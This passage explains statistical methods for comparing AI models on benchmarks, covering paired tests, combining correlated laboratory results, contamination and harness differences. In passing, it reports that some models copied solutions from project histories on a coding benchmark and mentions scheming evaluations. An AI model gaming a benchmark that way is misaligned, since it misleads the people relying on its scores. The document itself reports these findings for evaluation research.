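The analyst also can't estimate the size of the fall by combining p-value functions, as can be done in randomized experiments. Luo and colleagues' guarantee requires a constant effect, and on a pass/fail benchmark with both passes and fails, the only possible constant effect is zero. If compression lowered every score by 0.03, a pass would become 0.97 and a fail would become −0.03, and neither is a possible score. A constant effect of a whole point is also impossible. *Pre-analysis protocol for an observational study* (2022) explains that a unit that already scores 1 can't gain a point and a unit that scores 0 can't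 lose one.

An analyst can still subtract a value such as 0.03 from every difference, run the sign-flip test, and repeat this with other values to find those the test does not reject. In large samples, these values form roughly the usual interval for the average drop, which is 0.42 to 1.16 points for KV-FP8. But the interval has no exact guarantee, because the hypothesis behind each test cannot be literally true.

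### Loss probabilities and odds ratios

One substitute is $\pi$, the probability that a flip is a loss. Given the number of flips, the number of losses $B$ has a binomial distribution with probability $\pi$, so the analyst can test any value of $\pi$, not only one half:

$$p^{+}(\pi) = P(B \ge b), \qquad p^{-}(\pi) = P(B \le b).$$

These are lower confidence distributions, like the functions that a randomization test produces, and the analyst takes one limit from each. For KV-FP8, the estimate of $\pi$ is 0.544, with a 95% interval from 0.523 to 0.564.

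The exact test is conservative when there are few flips. In simulations from *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, the exact test at the 5% level rejected a true null barely more than 3% of the time, even with 100 pairs. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, came closer to 5%. For 60 losses and 40 gains, it lowers the p-value from 0.028 to 0.023, but it doesn't guarantee that a true null is rejected at most 5% of the time.

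The loss probability doesn't measure how common flips are. The drop in accuracy is the flip rate times $2\pi - 1$, which for KV-FP8 is $0.0903 \times 0.0872$, or 0.79 points. If the benchmarks contained twice as many items and the extra ones never flipped, the drop would halve, while $\pi$ and the p-value would stay the same. Kübler and colleagues use this fact to test with fewer items. They ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and found 5,604 items whose score never changed. The remaining items still included 2,116 of the 2,472 flips between the original and its 4-bit version. The same damage would cause a much larger drop in points on such a reduced benchmark than on the full one.

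The odds ratio allows a form of constant effect that pass/fail scores can have. Suppose the original model solves item $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the compressed version with probability $p_i'$, and that compression divides the odds of solving every item by the same number $\omega$. If the two outputs vary independently on each item, then

$$\frac{P(\text{loss})}{P(\text{gain})} = \frac{p_i(1-p_i')}{(1-p_i)\,p_i'} = \omega$$

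for easy and hard items alike. The estimate of $\omega$ is simply the number of losses divided by the number of gains. For KV-FP8 it is 1.19, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.29. With temperature set to zero, most outputs hardly vary, so it's safer to read 1.19 as the ratio of losses to gains than as a change in each item's odds.

If all the benchmarks share one $\omega$, the most powerful confidence distribution for it uses the total number of losses. This follows from a result by Cunen and Hjort (2015) in *Optimal inference via confidence distributions for two-by-two tables modelled as Poisson pairs*. They study rare events in a treatment group and a control group, modelling the two counts as Poisson variables, a standard choice for rare events, and taking the total number of events in each study as given. If the groups are the same size and treatment multiplies the risk by $\gamma$, each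 event falls in the treatment group with probability $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$. Cunen and Hjort show that the most powerful confidence distribution for a common $\gamma$ uses the sum of the treatment-group counts. Similarly, each flip is a loss with probability $\omega/(1+\omega)$, so losses take the place of treatment-group events. The pooled McNemar test is equivalent to evaluating the resulting distribution at $\omega = 1$, apart from a small correction for discreteness. In the worked example, the totals of 93 losses and 67 gains give an estimate of 1.39 for $\omega$, with an interval from just above 1 to 1.93.

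A common ratio is plausible for KV-FP8. The six ratios range from 0.80 on MuSR to 1.29 on MATH, and a chi-squared test of whether they differ gives a p-value of 0.42. The same test gives 0.009 for w8a16, so its pooled ratio of 1.05 may not describe any of the benchmarks well. However, repeated GPQA questions would exaggerate that result too.

With few events, such checks can miss large differences. Cunen and Hjort combine six studies of lidocaine, a drug given to heart-attack patients, and find that it multiplies the risk of death by between 1.01 and 3.01. To check whether the studies agree, they construct a confidence distribution for the ratio between the effects in the two studies that differ most. Its 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 17.81. They conclude that a common effect is appropriate, but the interval is also consistent with an effect many times larger in one study than in the other.

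### Intervals for the average effect

Many readers will want the answer in percentage points. For randomized experiments with pass/fail outcomes, analysts can compute exact intervals for the average effect without assuming a constant effect. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) explains that a hypothesis about the average is a large collection of sharp nulls, one for each way of filling in the missing outcomes. The analyst can reject an average only after rejecting every sharp null that produces it.

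Li and Ding (2015), in *Exact confidence intervals for the average causal effect on a binary outcome*, give an example with 24 units, half of them treated. Eight treated and five untreated units succeed, a difference of 25 percentage points, and the exact 95% interval runs from −12.5 to 54 points. Li and Ding's method needs 421 randomization tests to find this interval, while an earlier method needed 2,160. For matched pairs, *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* proves that about 80 tests are enough for 1,000 units. In that paper's simulation of 25 pairs whose outcomes hardly varied, nominal 95% intervals from the usual normal approximation contained the true average effect only 76% of the time.

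*Randomization Inference for Matched Pairs with Binary Outcomes* (2026) uses McNemar's test to simplify inference about the number of successes the treatment caused among the treated units, minus the number it prevented. In one example, a single binomial calculation rejects the hypothesis that this net number is zero or less. Testing that hypothesis would otherwise require checking 114,101 patterns of effects.

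These methods suit trials such as the one on novices in a biology laboratory, but they don't carry over directly to benchmarks, which have no missing outcomes to fill in. In this run, the model got exactly 199 fewer of the 25,282 items right with KV-FP8 than without it, so the uncertainty is about other items and other runs.

For other items, an analyst can use a simpler method from Li and Ding, who build one of their intervals from two others. The analyst finds a 97.5% interval for the rate of losses and another for the rate of gains, then takes the smallest and largest values of the loss rate minus the gain rate that the two intervals allow. For KV-FP8, this gives a drop of about 0.2 to 1.4 points. That is wider than the normal approximation's 0.42 to 1.16, but with exact binomial limits, coverage is at least 95% for any number of independently drawn items.

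Both intervals describe an average that counts each item equally, so MMLU-Pro gets 48% of the weight and IFEval 2%. If each benchmark counted equally instead, the estimated drop would be 0.41 points, with an approximate interval from −0.16 to 0.99. That interval includes zero, so the same answers would no longer show a clear decline.

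## Two laboratories using the same test questions

The six benchmarks in the compression study mostly contained different questions, but separate laboratories often test models on the same public benchmark. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it runs models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark. OpenAI says in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it reports results on the same tasks. If two such laboratories both find model X ahead of model Y, their results provide more evidence than one result would, but usually less than two independent results would.

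### Fixed items and random items

Suppose both laboratories run X and Y on the same $n$ items with the same harness, and each generates its own outputs. Let $d_{ij}$ be X's score minus Y's score on item $i$ in laboratory $j$:

$$d_{ij} = \theta + a_i + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\theta$ is X's average lead over the whole population of questions that the benchmark represents, $a_i$ is how much more item $i$ favours X than the average question does, and $e_{ij}$ is chance variation in the outputs. Both laboratories have the same $a_i$, because they use the same items, but each has its own $e_{ij}$. Averaged over the items, laboratory $j$ finds a lead of

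$$D_j = \theta + \bar a + \bar e_j.$$

If a reader only cares about these $n$ items, $\bar a$ is part of what they want to estimate, and the only errors are $\bar e_1$ and $\bar e_2$, which are independent. If the reader wants to know which model is better at programming in general, $\bar a$ is also an error, and both laboratories share it.

| Hypothesis | Source of chance | The two laboratories' tests |
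|---|---|---|
| X and Y do equally well on every one of these items | Outputs | Independent |
| X's average lead on these items is zero | Outputs | Independent |
| X's average lead in the wider population is zero | Items and outputs | Correlated, unless no item favours either model |

To test the first hypothesis, an analyst can run a sign-flip test on each laboratory's scores and combine the p-values with Fisher's or Stouffer's method, as for two randomized experiments. Rejecting this hypothesis shows only that the models differ on some of these items. For the second, each laboratory's margin of error should include only output noise, because adding item noise would make it too wide.

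Independence also requires the laboratories to generate their outputs separately. If the second laboratory reuses the first one's saved answers, or reproduces them exactly because both set the temperature to zero, its results add no evidence about any of the three hypotheses.

Most claims about AI models concern the wider population of tasks, but the published margins of error don't always account for the choice of tasks. The developers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, based their confidence intervals on output noise alone, which Wang calls incorrect. Two laboratories that did the same could each report a narrow interval around one model's lead over another, even if that lead came from the choice of tasks.

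### How strong the correlation is

Let $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ be the variance of $a_i$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{out}}$ the variance of $e_{ij}$. When the items are random draws, each laboratory's result has variance $(\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{out}})/n$. The only term that the two results share is $\bar a$, so their covariance is $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}/n$. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

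$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{out}}}.$$

The number of items cancels out, so a bigger benchmark makes both results more precise but no less correlated.

Wang's measurements give an idea of the size of $\rho$ when each model answers each item once:

| Comparison | What Wang found | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two training runs from the same starting point, on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified | Standard error from items about 1/6 of that from outputs | About 0.03 |
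| Different finished models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems | Standard error from items typically less than 1/2 of that from outputs | Below 0.2 |
| Typical pairs of models on HumanEval | Total standard error about 4 points, of which 1 to 2 remain after averaging away output noise | About 0.06 to 0.25 |
| Pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, at temperature 0.8 | Output noise larger | Below 0.5 |
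| The same test at temperature 0.2 | Item noise larger | Above 0.5 |

The total noise on CRUXEval was about the same at both temperatures. Readers therefore can't infer the correlation $\rho$ from the laboratories' standard errors, which may be about the same whether $\rho$ is low or high.

Two laboratories that average several answers per item can have more strongly correlated results than two that collect only one, because averaging reduces only the output noise. A correlation of 0.2 with one answer per item rises to 0.5 with four answers and 0.8 with sixteen. Averaging makes each result more accurate, but the second result then adds less to the first.

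If both laboratories publish their scores item by item, the analyst can estimate $\rho$ by correlating $d_{i1}$ with $d_{i2}$ across items. One laboratory's data are enough if it has several answers per item, but the analyst has to subtract the output noise that remains in the spread of the item averages. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per item, omitting this correction gave errors of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

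### What ignoring the correlation costs

If every pair of $m$ studies has correlation $\rho$, the combined $z$-score in Stouffer's method has variance $1 + (m-1)\rho$ instead of 1. A one-sided test at a nominal 5% then rejects a true hypothesis with probability

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}}\right).$$

| Correlation | True error rate, two studies | True error rate, five studies |
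|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.03 | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| 0.2 | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| 0.8 | 11.0% | 21.1% |

Using the same test questions probably raises the error rate only modestly when two laboratories compare finished models with one answer per item. The error rate rises further with each additional laboratory, and with any positive correlation between their results it approaches 50%.

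An analyst who knows $\rho$ can correct for the correlation by including it in the variance. The average of $m$ equally precise results is as precise as the average of $m/(1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. This number never exceeds $1/\rho$, so with a correlation of 0.5, the average from a thousand laboratories running the same benchmark is less precise than the average from two independent studies.

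### Flipping labels jointly

When the item-level scores are available, the analyst does not need to estimate the correlation. For the sign-flip test, the analyst decides at random, once per item, whether to swap the labels X and Y, and applies that decision to both laboratories' scores. The two laboratories' differences on an item then change sign together, so the reshuffled data keep the dependence created by the shared items.

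For example, suppose that in each laboratory X wins on 60 items and Y on 40. X wins in both laboratories on 40 items, and Y wins in both on 20. The remaining wins are on items where the other laboratory found a tie. The combined score is 120 wins to 80.

- Flipping each laboratory's labels separately treats these as 200 fair coin tosses, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.003.
- Flipping jointly gives 0.014, because the 60 items with the same winner in both laboratories each move the total by two.
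- Either laboratory alone would have a p-value of 0.028.

The second laboratory strengthens the evidence, but by much less than it appears to under separate flipping. Joint flipping is equivalent to treating the two laboratories as two runs of one benchmark and adding up each item's scores before the test.

The joint-flipping test is exact if swapping the models' names on an item, in both laboratories at once, leaves the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. With many items, it is approximately valid for the weaker hypothesis that X's average lead in the population is zero. It is also valid for the hypothesis that the models do equally well on every item, as is separate flipping. An analyst who isn't sure which hypothesis readers have in mind can therefore use joint flipping for both.

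### Giving each laboratory different items

Laboratories that plan their evaluations together can prevent the problem by splitting the benchmark questions at random into two halves and using one half each. If the questions are independent draws from a population, the two halves are independent, and the usual combining functions apply. Variants of the same question have to go to the same laboratory.

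This costs nothing in precision if the laboratories make the same total number of runs. When both run all $n$ items once, the average of their results has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{out}}/2}{n}.$$

If each laboratory runs half of the items twice, each result has variance $(\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{out}}/2)/(n/2)$. Averaging the two independent results halves this variance and gives the same formula.

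If the two laboratories split the questions with no overlap, they cannot compare scores on the same questions, which is the easiest way to discover that one of them has a faulty harness. They could solve this by both running a small shared set of questions and leaving one laboratory's scores on that set out of the pool.

### When only summary results are available

Laboratories often publish only a score and a margin of error, which are not enough to calculate the correlation between their estimates. The simplest safe method is then to average the two estimates and claim no gain in precision. Whatever the correlation, the standard error of the average is at most the average of the two standard errors. With hundreds of questions, the average is also close to normally distributed, so an interval extending 1.96 times that upper limit on either side has approximately 95% coverage or better.

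Statisticians have also developed rules that work for p-values with any form of dependence. Under the best-known rule, twice the average of the p-values is itself a valid p-value. Vovk and Wang (2012), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit this rule to Ludger Rüschendorf and, independently, Xiao-Li Meng. No factor smaller than 2 works in general. For example, suppose the first p-value is below 0.05 in 5% of repetitions, as it should be, and whenever this happens the second is exactly 0.05 minus the first. Each p-value can still be uniform on its own, but their average is 0.025 in 5% of repetitions, so it has to be doubled.

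Doubling the average of two p-values gives a valid p-value however the two are related. Two laboratories that share items won't have results related in the peculiar way that makes the full factor of 2 necessary. If their p-values are always identical, the plain average needs no correction, as the thresholds in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) imply.

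With only two studies, there is little reason to combine the p-values by doubling their average. Twice the average of two p-values is their sum, and the Bonferroni method, which doubles the smaller one, never gives a larger result. For p-values of 0.01 and 0.50, the sum is 0.51 and Bonferroni gives 0.02. For 0.05 and 0.05, both methods give 0.10, so two results that were each on the edge of significance combine into one that is not significant. Edgington's method, which assumes independence, gives 0.005 for the same pair.

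Averaging becomes more attractive as the number of studies grows, because Bonferroni multiplies the smallest p-value by that number. Vovk and Wang give similar rules for other averages. The geometric mean must be multiplied by 2 for two studies and by at most about 2.72 for more. The harmonic mean must be multiplied by about 3.6 for five studies, and this factor grows slowly without limit as studies are added.

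### Averaged e-values and voting

Another approach replaces p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. In that case, it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20, so a larger e-value is stronger evidence against the hypothesis. An average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they are dependent, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values.

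Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, apply this to whole curves. They compute an e-value for each possible effect size to find which sizes the data rule out. Weighted averages of these curves are valid under any dependence. Multiplying the curves gives stronger evidence but requires independence. Unlike p-value functions, these curves let readers choose the confidence level after seeing the result, with a guarantee on the error rate relative to the chosen level. Koobs and Koning developed them to show that an effect is small, which would suit a laboratory that wants to show that two models are nearly equal.

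*Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence* (Lin, 2026) uses a simpler kind of e-value to get confidence regions from dependent p-value functions. For each candidate effect, a study's e-value is 40 if the effect lies outside its 97.5% interval and 0 if it lies inside. At the true effect, the expected value is at most 40 × 0.025 = 1. The average over two studies reaches 20 if either study excludes the candidate, so the combined 95% region is the overlap of the two 97.5% intervals. This is the Bonferroni method applied to intervals. In Lin's example, the intervals run from −1.3 to 0.6 and from −0.4 to 1.4, so the combined region runs from −0.4 to 0.6.

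More generally, a combined region can include every effect that lies in at least a chosen number of the studies' intervals. With five laboratories, for example, the effects that lie in at least three of their 97% intervals form a valid 95% region. The analyst has to choose this threshold before seeing the results. Lin also gives a rule that uses several thresholds at once, so the analyst need not choose just one.

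Lin designed the method for repeated random splits of one data set, where computing a combined curve point by point can take a long time. Computing time hardly matters for a single effect measured by a few laboratories, but the method is still useful there because a reader can get the 97.5% or 97% intervals from published estimates and standard errors and compare them by eye. Lin notes that such methods can be conservative when the dependence is strong and positive, which is the kind that shared test questions produce.

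### The Cauchy combination

The Cauchy combination aims to be less conservative. It transforms each p-value into $\tan\{\pi(1/2 - p)\}$, averages the results, and converts the average $T$ back into a p-value with $1/2 - \arctan(T)/\pi$. If the hypothesis is true, each transformed p-value follows a Cauchy distribution. This distribution has such heavy tails that an average of independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw, as does an average of identical draws. The combined p-value is therefore exact for both independent and perfectly correlated studies.

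Between those extremes, the guarantee is weaker. Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests*, prove that for a broad class of dependence the method's error rate does not exceed the nominal level as that level approaches zero. They also show that an uncorrected harmonic mean has exactly the right error rate in the same limit. Neither result guarantees the error rate of a test at the 5% level.

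*Fixed-Level Calibration of the Cauchy Combination Test* (Ota, 2026) examines ordinary significance levels. It models each study's $z$-score as the sum of one shared factor and independent noise, the same structure as shared items and separate outputs. Ota shows that with a fixed positive correlation, the Cauchy combination's error rate does not settle at the nominal level as the number of studies grows. At a correlation of 0.5 and a nominal level of 5%, numerical integration of this model gives a true error rate of about 5.4% for two studies and almost 9% for an unlimited number, compared with 9% and 50% for Stouffer's method. For a handful of laboratories, the Cauchy combination's error rate is therefore close to the nominal level, but not exactly equal to it.

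The method also turns a one-sided p-value close to 1 into a large negative number. Yang and Xue (2026) warn in *Asymptotic Theory for Combining Dependent p-Values for Global Hypothesis Testing* that this can cancel a real signal from another study. For example, p-values of 0.001 and 0.999 combine to exactly 0.5. Yang and Xue also show that when the individual p-values are approximate, their errors can make the combined result unreliable at very small significance levels, even if the studies are independent.

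### The price of protection

The following table compares the methods when all the laboratories get the same estimate with the same standard error. It gives the distance from the estimate to either end of the 95% interval, in units of one laboratory's standard error.

| Method | Two laboratories | Five laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer, assuming independence | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| Stouffer, correcting for a known correlation of 0.5 | 1.70 | 1.52 |
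| One laboratory alone | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Average estimate with no gain in precision | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Cauchy combination | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Twice the average p-value | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Bonferroni | 2.24 | 2.58 |
| Averaged e-values, tuned for this confidence level | 2.72 | 2.72 |

Twice the average p-value gives a wider interval than using one laboratory's result alone. Averaged e-values give a still wider one, because their flexibility requires stronger evidence from each study. Voting by three laboratories out of five gives 2.17, and Lin's rule with several vote counts gives 2.38 with its default settings. Only the methods that use the actual correlation improve on a single laboratory's result here, so laboratories have good reason to publish item-level scores.

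The ranking changes when the laboratories disagree. If two estimates are 3 standard errors apart, the Bonferroni interval is 1.48 standard errors wide, while the interval from twice the average p-value is 6.92 wide. If they are more than 4.48 apart, the Bonferroni interval is empty. As with Fisher's method, disagreement narrows the Bonferroni interval. With a correlation of 0.5, item and output noise would produce a gap of at least 3 standard errors only about three times in a thousand, so the laboratories should look for a difference in how they ran the models.

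### Errors that every laboratory shares

All of these methods assume that each laboratory's p-value would be valid on its own. Item noise satisfies this assumption, because a new draw of questions is as likely to favour Y as X, and each laboratory can include this noise in its margin of error. Bias is different. If X's developer trained it on the benchmark's answers, X's lead is too large in every laboratory, and it would be too large again on new questions that leaked in the same way. Each laboratory's result becomes

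$$D_j = \theta + \beta + \bar a + \bar e_j,$$

where $\beta$ is the bias. As with the tasks missing from METR's trials, pooling leaves $\beta$ in place and narrows the interval around it. Suppose $\beta$ equals one laboratory's standard error and the random errors are independent. One laboratory's 95% interval then contains $\theta$ 83% of the time. The pooled interval from two laboratories contains it 71% of the time, and the pooled interval from ten, only 11%.

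SWE-bench Verified is a documented case. OpenAI published this set of 500 problems from public software projects in 2024, after experts had screened out faulty ones. For each problem, a model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

Part of the reason was contamination, meaning that benchmark material had entered the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over up to 15 turns per problem. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or specific details of the problem text word for word. Gemini did so in one case when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the correct fix while asking, so a separate model checked that it had not revealed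 too much.

OpenAI also reviewed 138 problems that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. A correct solution would fail such tests whichever laboratory ran them.

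The flaws and the contamination reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details that someone solving the problem from scratch would have no reason to include. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required and the software version that introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 6-point rise in the best published score over the previous six months. Memorization may not explain all 31, and the audit does not establish how much contamination changed the gap between any two models. If both models had memorized the same number of answers, the bias in X's lead could be close to zero.

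Agreement between laboratories is not evidence against this kind of bias, because two laboratories with different staff, hardware and random outputs would still give X credit for the same remembered answers. A test for heterogeneity would not detect the bias. If the question is only which model passes more of these 500 tests, remembered answers cause no bias, because remembering the answer is one way of passing. Contamination matters when the claim is about programming ability in general, which is also when shared test questions make the laboratories' results correlated.

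Changing to another benchmark helps only if the new one is sound. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with human oversight had identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and human reviewers had identified 249. Some tests were too strict and others could pass incomplete fixes, so scores could be too low or too high. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

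To remedy bias, laboratories can use private questions, or ones written after both models finished training, and can agree on which faulty questions to drop before they see how the models scored. If they have to use the old questions, an analyst may still be able to argue that the bias in X's lead is at most $B$ points in either direction. The analyst should then pool the results in the usual way and move each end of the interval outwards by $B$. This extra width stays the same however many laboratories take part.

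## The same model name with different scores

Meta's LLaMA 65B has two published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.7% with HELM, Stanford's evaluation harness, and 48.8% with another harness, lm-eval-harness. On an exam this long, the standard error from the choice of questions is less than half a point, so chance can't explain a 15-point gap. Harnesses can score a multiple-choice question in several ways, for example by the letter the model writes or by the answer text it gives the highest probability.

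Matching names for the model and the benchmark therefore do not show that two laboratories tested the same thing.

### Treatments with hidden versions

Causal inference has a standard condition for this, which Donald Rubin named the "stable unit treatment value assumption" in 1980. It requires that one unit's treatment not affect another unit's outcome, and that a treatment not have hidden versions that lead to different outcomes. If two hospitals both report giving aspirin, but one gives 75 milligrams and the other 300, "the effect of aspirin" could mean two different numbers.

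Let $s_i(m, v)$ be model $m$'s expected score on item $i$ when a laboratory runs it with setup $v$. A reader can ignore the setup only if $s_i(m, v)$ is the same for every setup in use. At least six parts of the setup can change the score. Some of the examples below come from OpenAI (2025), which ran its own safety tests on its models and Anthropic's.

- The harness can change the score even if the model's output is identical. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it per token (a word or part of a word) and per word from the same predictions. Llama-2-7B beats OPT-6.7B by 5.4 on the first scale (5.47 against 10.86) and by 3.5 on the second (8.79 against 12.29).
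- The prompt includes instructions that the user never sees. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", which Claude models do not. In a test of whether a maths tutor could avoid giving away answers, adding one raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75.
- Tools such as web browsing can make a test of factual knowledge almost trivial. Without browsing, Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions.
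- The reasoning budget sets how much a model works through a problem before answering. More is not always better: Claude Opus 4 did worse on OpenAI's tests for scheming with reasoning switched on.
- The serving provider runs the model on its own hardware and software, which can change the output.
- The snapshot is the exact release behind a name. The *Every Eval Ever* guidelines ask for names such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", yet the most frequently tested model in the collection appears as plain "GPT-4o", with 4,443 runs.

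Hidden versions don't invalidate a single laboratory's test. If a laboratory runs models X and Y with one setup, a sign-flip test still compares X with Y in that setup. The trouble starts with pooling, because laboratory $j$ estimates

$$\theta_j = \text{average over items of } \big[s_i(X, v_j) - s_i(Y, v_j)\big],$$

and a common effect requires $\theta_1 = \theta_2$. This is weaker than requiring identical setups. The scores may differ as long as the gap between the models doesn't.

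### Equal and unequal shifts

Suppose X scores 70 and Y scores 60 in the first laboratory. The second laboratory uses a stricter harness, which could affect the scores in several ways:

| Laboratory and harness | X | Y | X's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Second, both models lose 15 points | 55 | 45 | 10 |
| Second, X loses 5 points and Y loses 15 | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Second, each model loses a fifth of its right answers | 56 | 48 | 8 |

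If both models score 15 points lower in the second laboratory, X's lead is still 10 points and the analyst can pool it. If the lead has a standard error of 2 points in each laboratory and the errors are independent, the pooled lead is 10 points, with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 12.8. But a reader who took X's score from the first laboratory and Y's from the second would calculate a lead of 25 points.

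If the harness lowers Y's score more than X's, the laboratories are estimating different effects. The pooled lead is 15, with an interval from 12.2 to 17.8, which contains neither 10 nor 20.

A harness can treat both models alike and still change the difference between their scores. In the last row, it rejects a fifth of right answers because of their formatting, which shrinks the lead from 10 points to 8. The ratio of the scores stays at 1.17, so the analyst should pool ratios here. As with the Copilot experiments, where percentages and raw counts gave different answers, the effect has to be constant on the scale the analyst uses.

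Comparing the two laboratories' leads is a weak check. If each lead has a standard error of 2 points, a test at the 5% level would detect a true difference of 4 points between them only about 29% of the time.

Unequal shifts do happen. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published research. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. Batzner and colleagues list results for two versions of Claude in two scaffolds:

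| Scaffold | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

These percentages fit a test with 45 tasks. If we treat the four scores as independent, the two leads differ by 44 points with a standard error of 14, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. Precision weighting would give Opus 4.5 a pooled lead of 15 points, with an interval from 1 to 29. This pooled figure doesn't describe the lead on either scaffold, even though it looks like a significant improvement.

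Sometimes both comparisons are legitimate but useful for different decisions. On CocoaBench, another test of agents, GPT-5.4 beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11.1 points when both use a scaffold called OpenClaw, and by 19.6 points when each uses its own developer's scaffold. A company that will build its own agent probably wants something like the first number, while a customer choosing between the finished products wants the second.

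### Rerunning the same recipe

*Every Eval Ever* is a public repository of evaluation results from papers, leaderboards and harness logs, converted from 31 formats into one. It covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues used it to check whether other people could reproduce published results by running the same evaluations.

They took HELM's official records for three models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 benchmarks and reran all 42 combinations locally. The official and local runs both used HELM with the same recipe, so the comparison tests one harness at two sites. Differences between harnesses would add to any disagreement. They matched questions using a code computed from the prompt and the reference answer, then counted how often the official and local scores were identical.

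The questions matched for 39 of the 42 combinations. The other three were all on Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The official and local records each had 1,000 questions with the same numbering, but none of the questions were the same. HELM draws the questions from a table with a fixed random seed, and a newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had put the table's rows in a different order. An analyst who matched the questions by number would have made 1,000 pairs of unrelated questions.

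The largest disagreement among the rest was for Pythia on a reasoning benchmark. Pythia's official score was zero because each answer began with a line break and the recipe told the harness to cut answers at the first line break, which left them all empty. The official run had apparently gone through a hosting company, Together.ai, while the local run used different software and got low but non-zero scores. The fault would distort any comparison between Pythia and another model on that benchmark.

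On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of each model's scores agreed. This recipe samples answers at random, so chance alone could explain the disagreement. If an answer passes with probability $p$ on each run, two runs agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 0.92 when $p$ is about 0.04 or 0.96.

The official records also hold only one answer per question, while the local ones hold five, and one of the metrics gives credit if any of the five is right. A model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly would have a 41% chance of passing it with five independent answers. A model that always repeats its first answer would gain nothing from the extra four, so this difference could change the gap between two models' scores.

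Item-level scores, unlike agreement rates, show whether the disagreements favour one side. An analyst with such scores from two laboratories can test whether the setups changed X's lead. For each item, the analyst subtracts X's lead in the second laboratory from its lead in the first, then runs a sign-flip test on the differences. If the setups don't matter and the laboratories generated their outputs separately, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose X's lead is one point larger in the first laboratory on 30 items, one point larger in the second on 14, and equal on the rest. The two-sided p-value is then 0.023, which is evidence against a common effect.

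### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. According to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, both companies also tested their own models for comparison, but they designed their tests so differently that the results are hard to summarize together.

In its half, OpenAI ran largely the same tests on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as on its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public API and usually left their reasoning on. It says it was not aiming for exact "apples-to-apples" comparisons, partly because it knew its own models better.

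The grader was one source of unequal treatment. StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, used 60 questions with about 20 variations each, and an automatic grader scored the answers. The grader often marked a model down for steering a user towards something harmless instead of refusing bluntly, and it made this mistake more often with the Claude models. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI concluded that grader errors accounted for most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. A sign-flip test on the original scores could have found a significant difference caused mainly by those errors.

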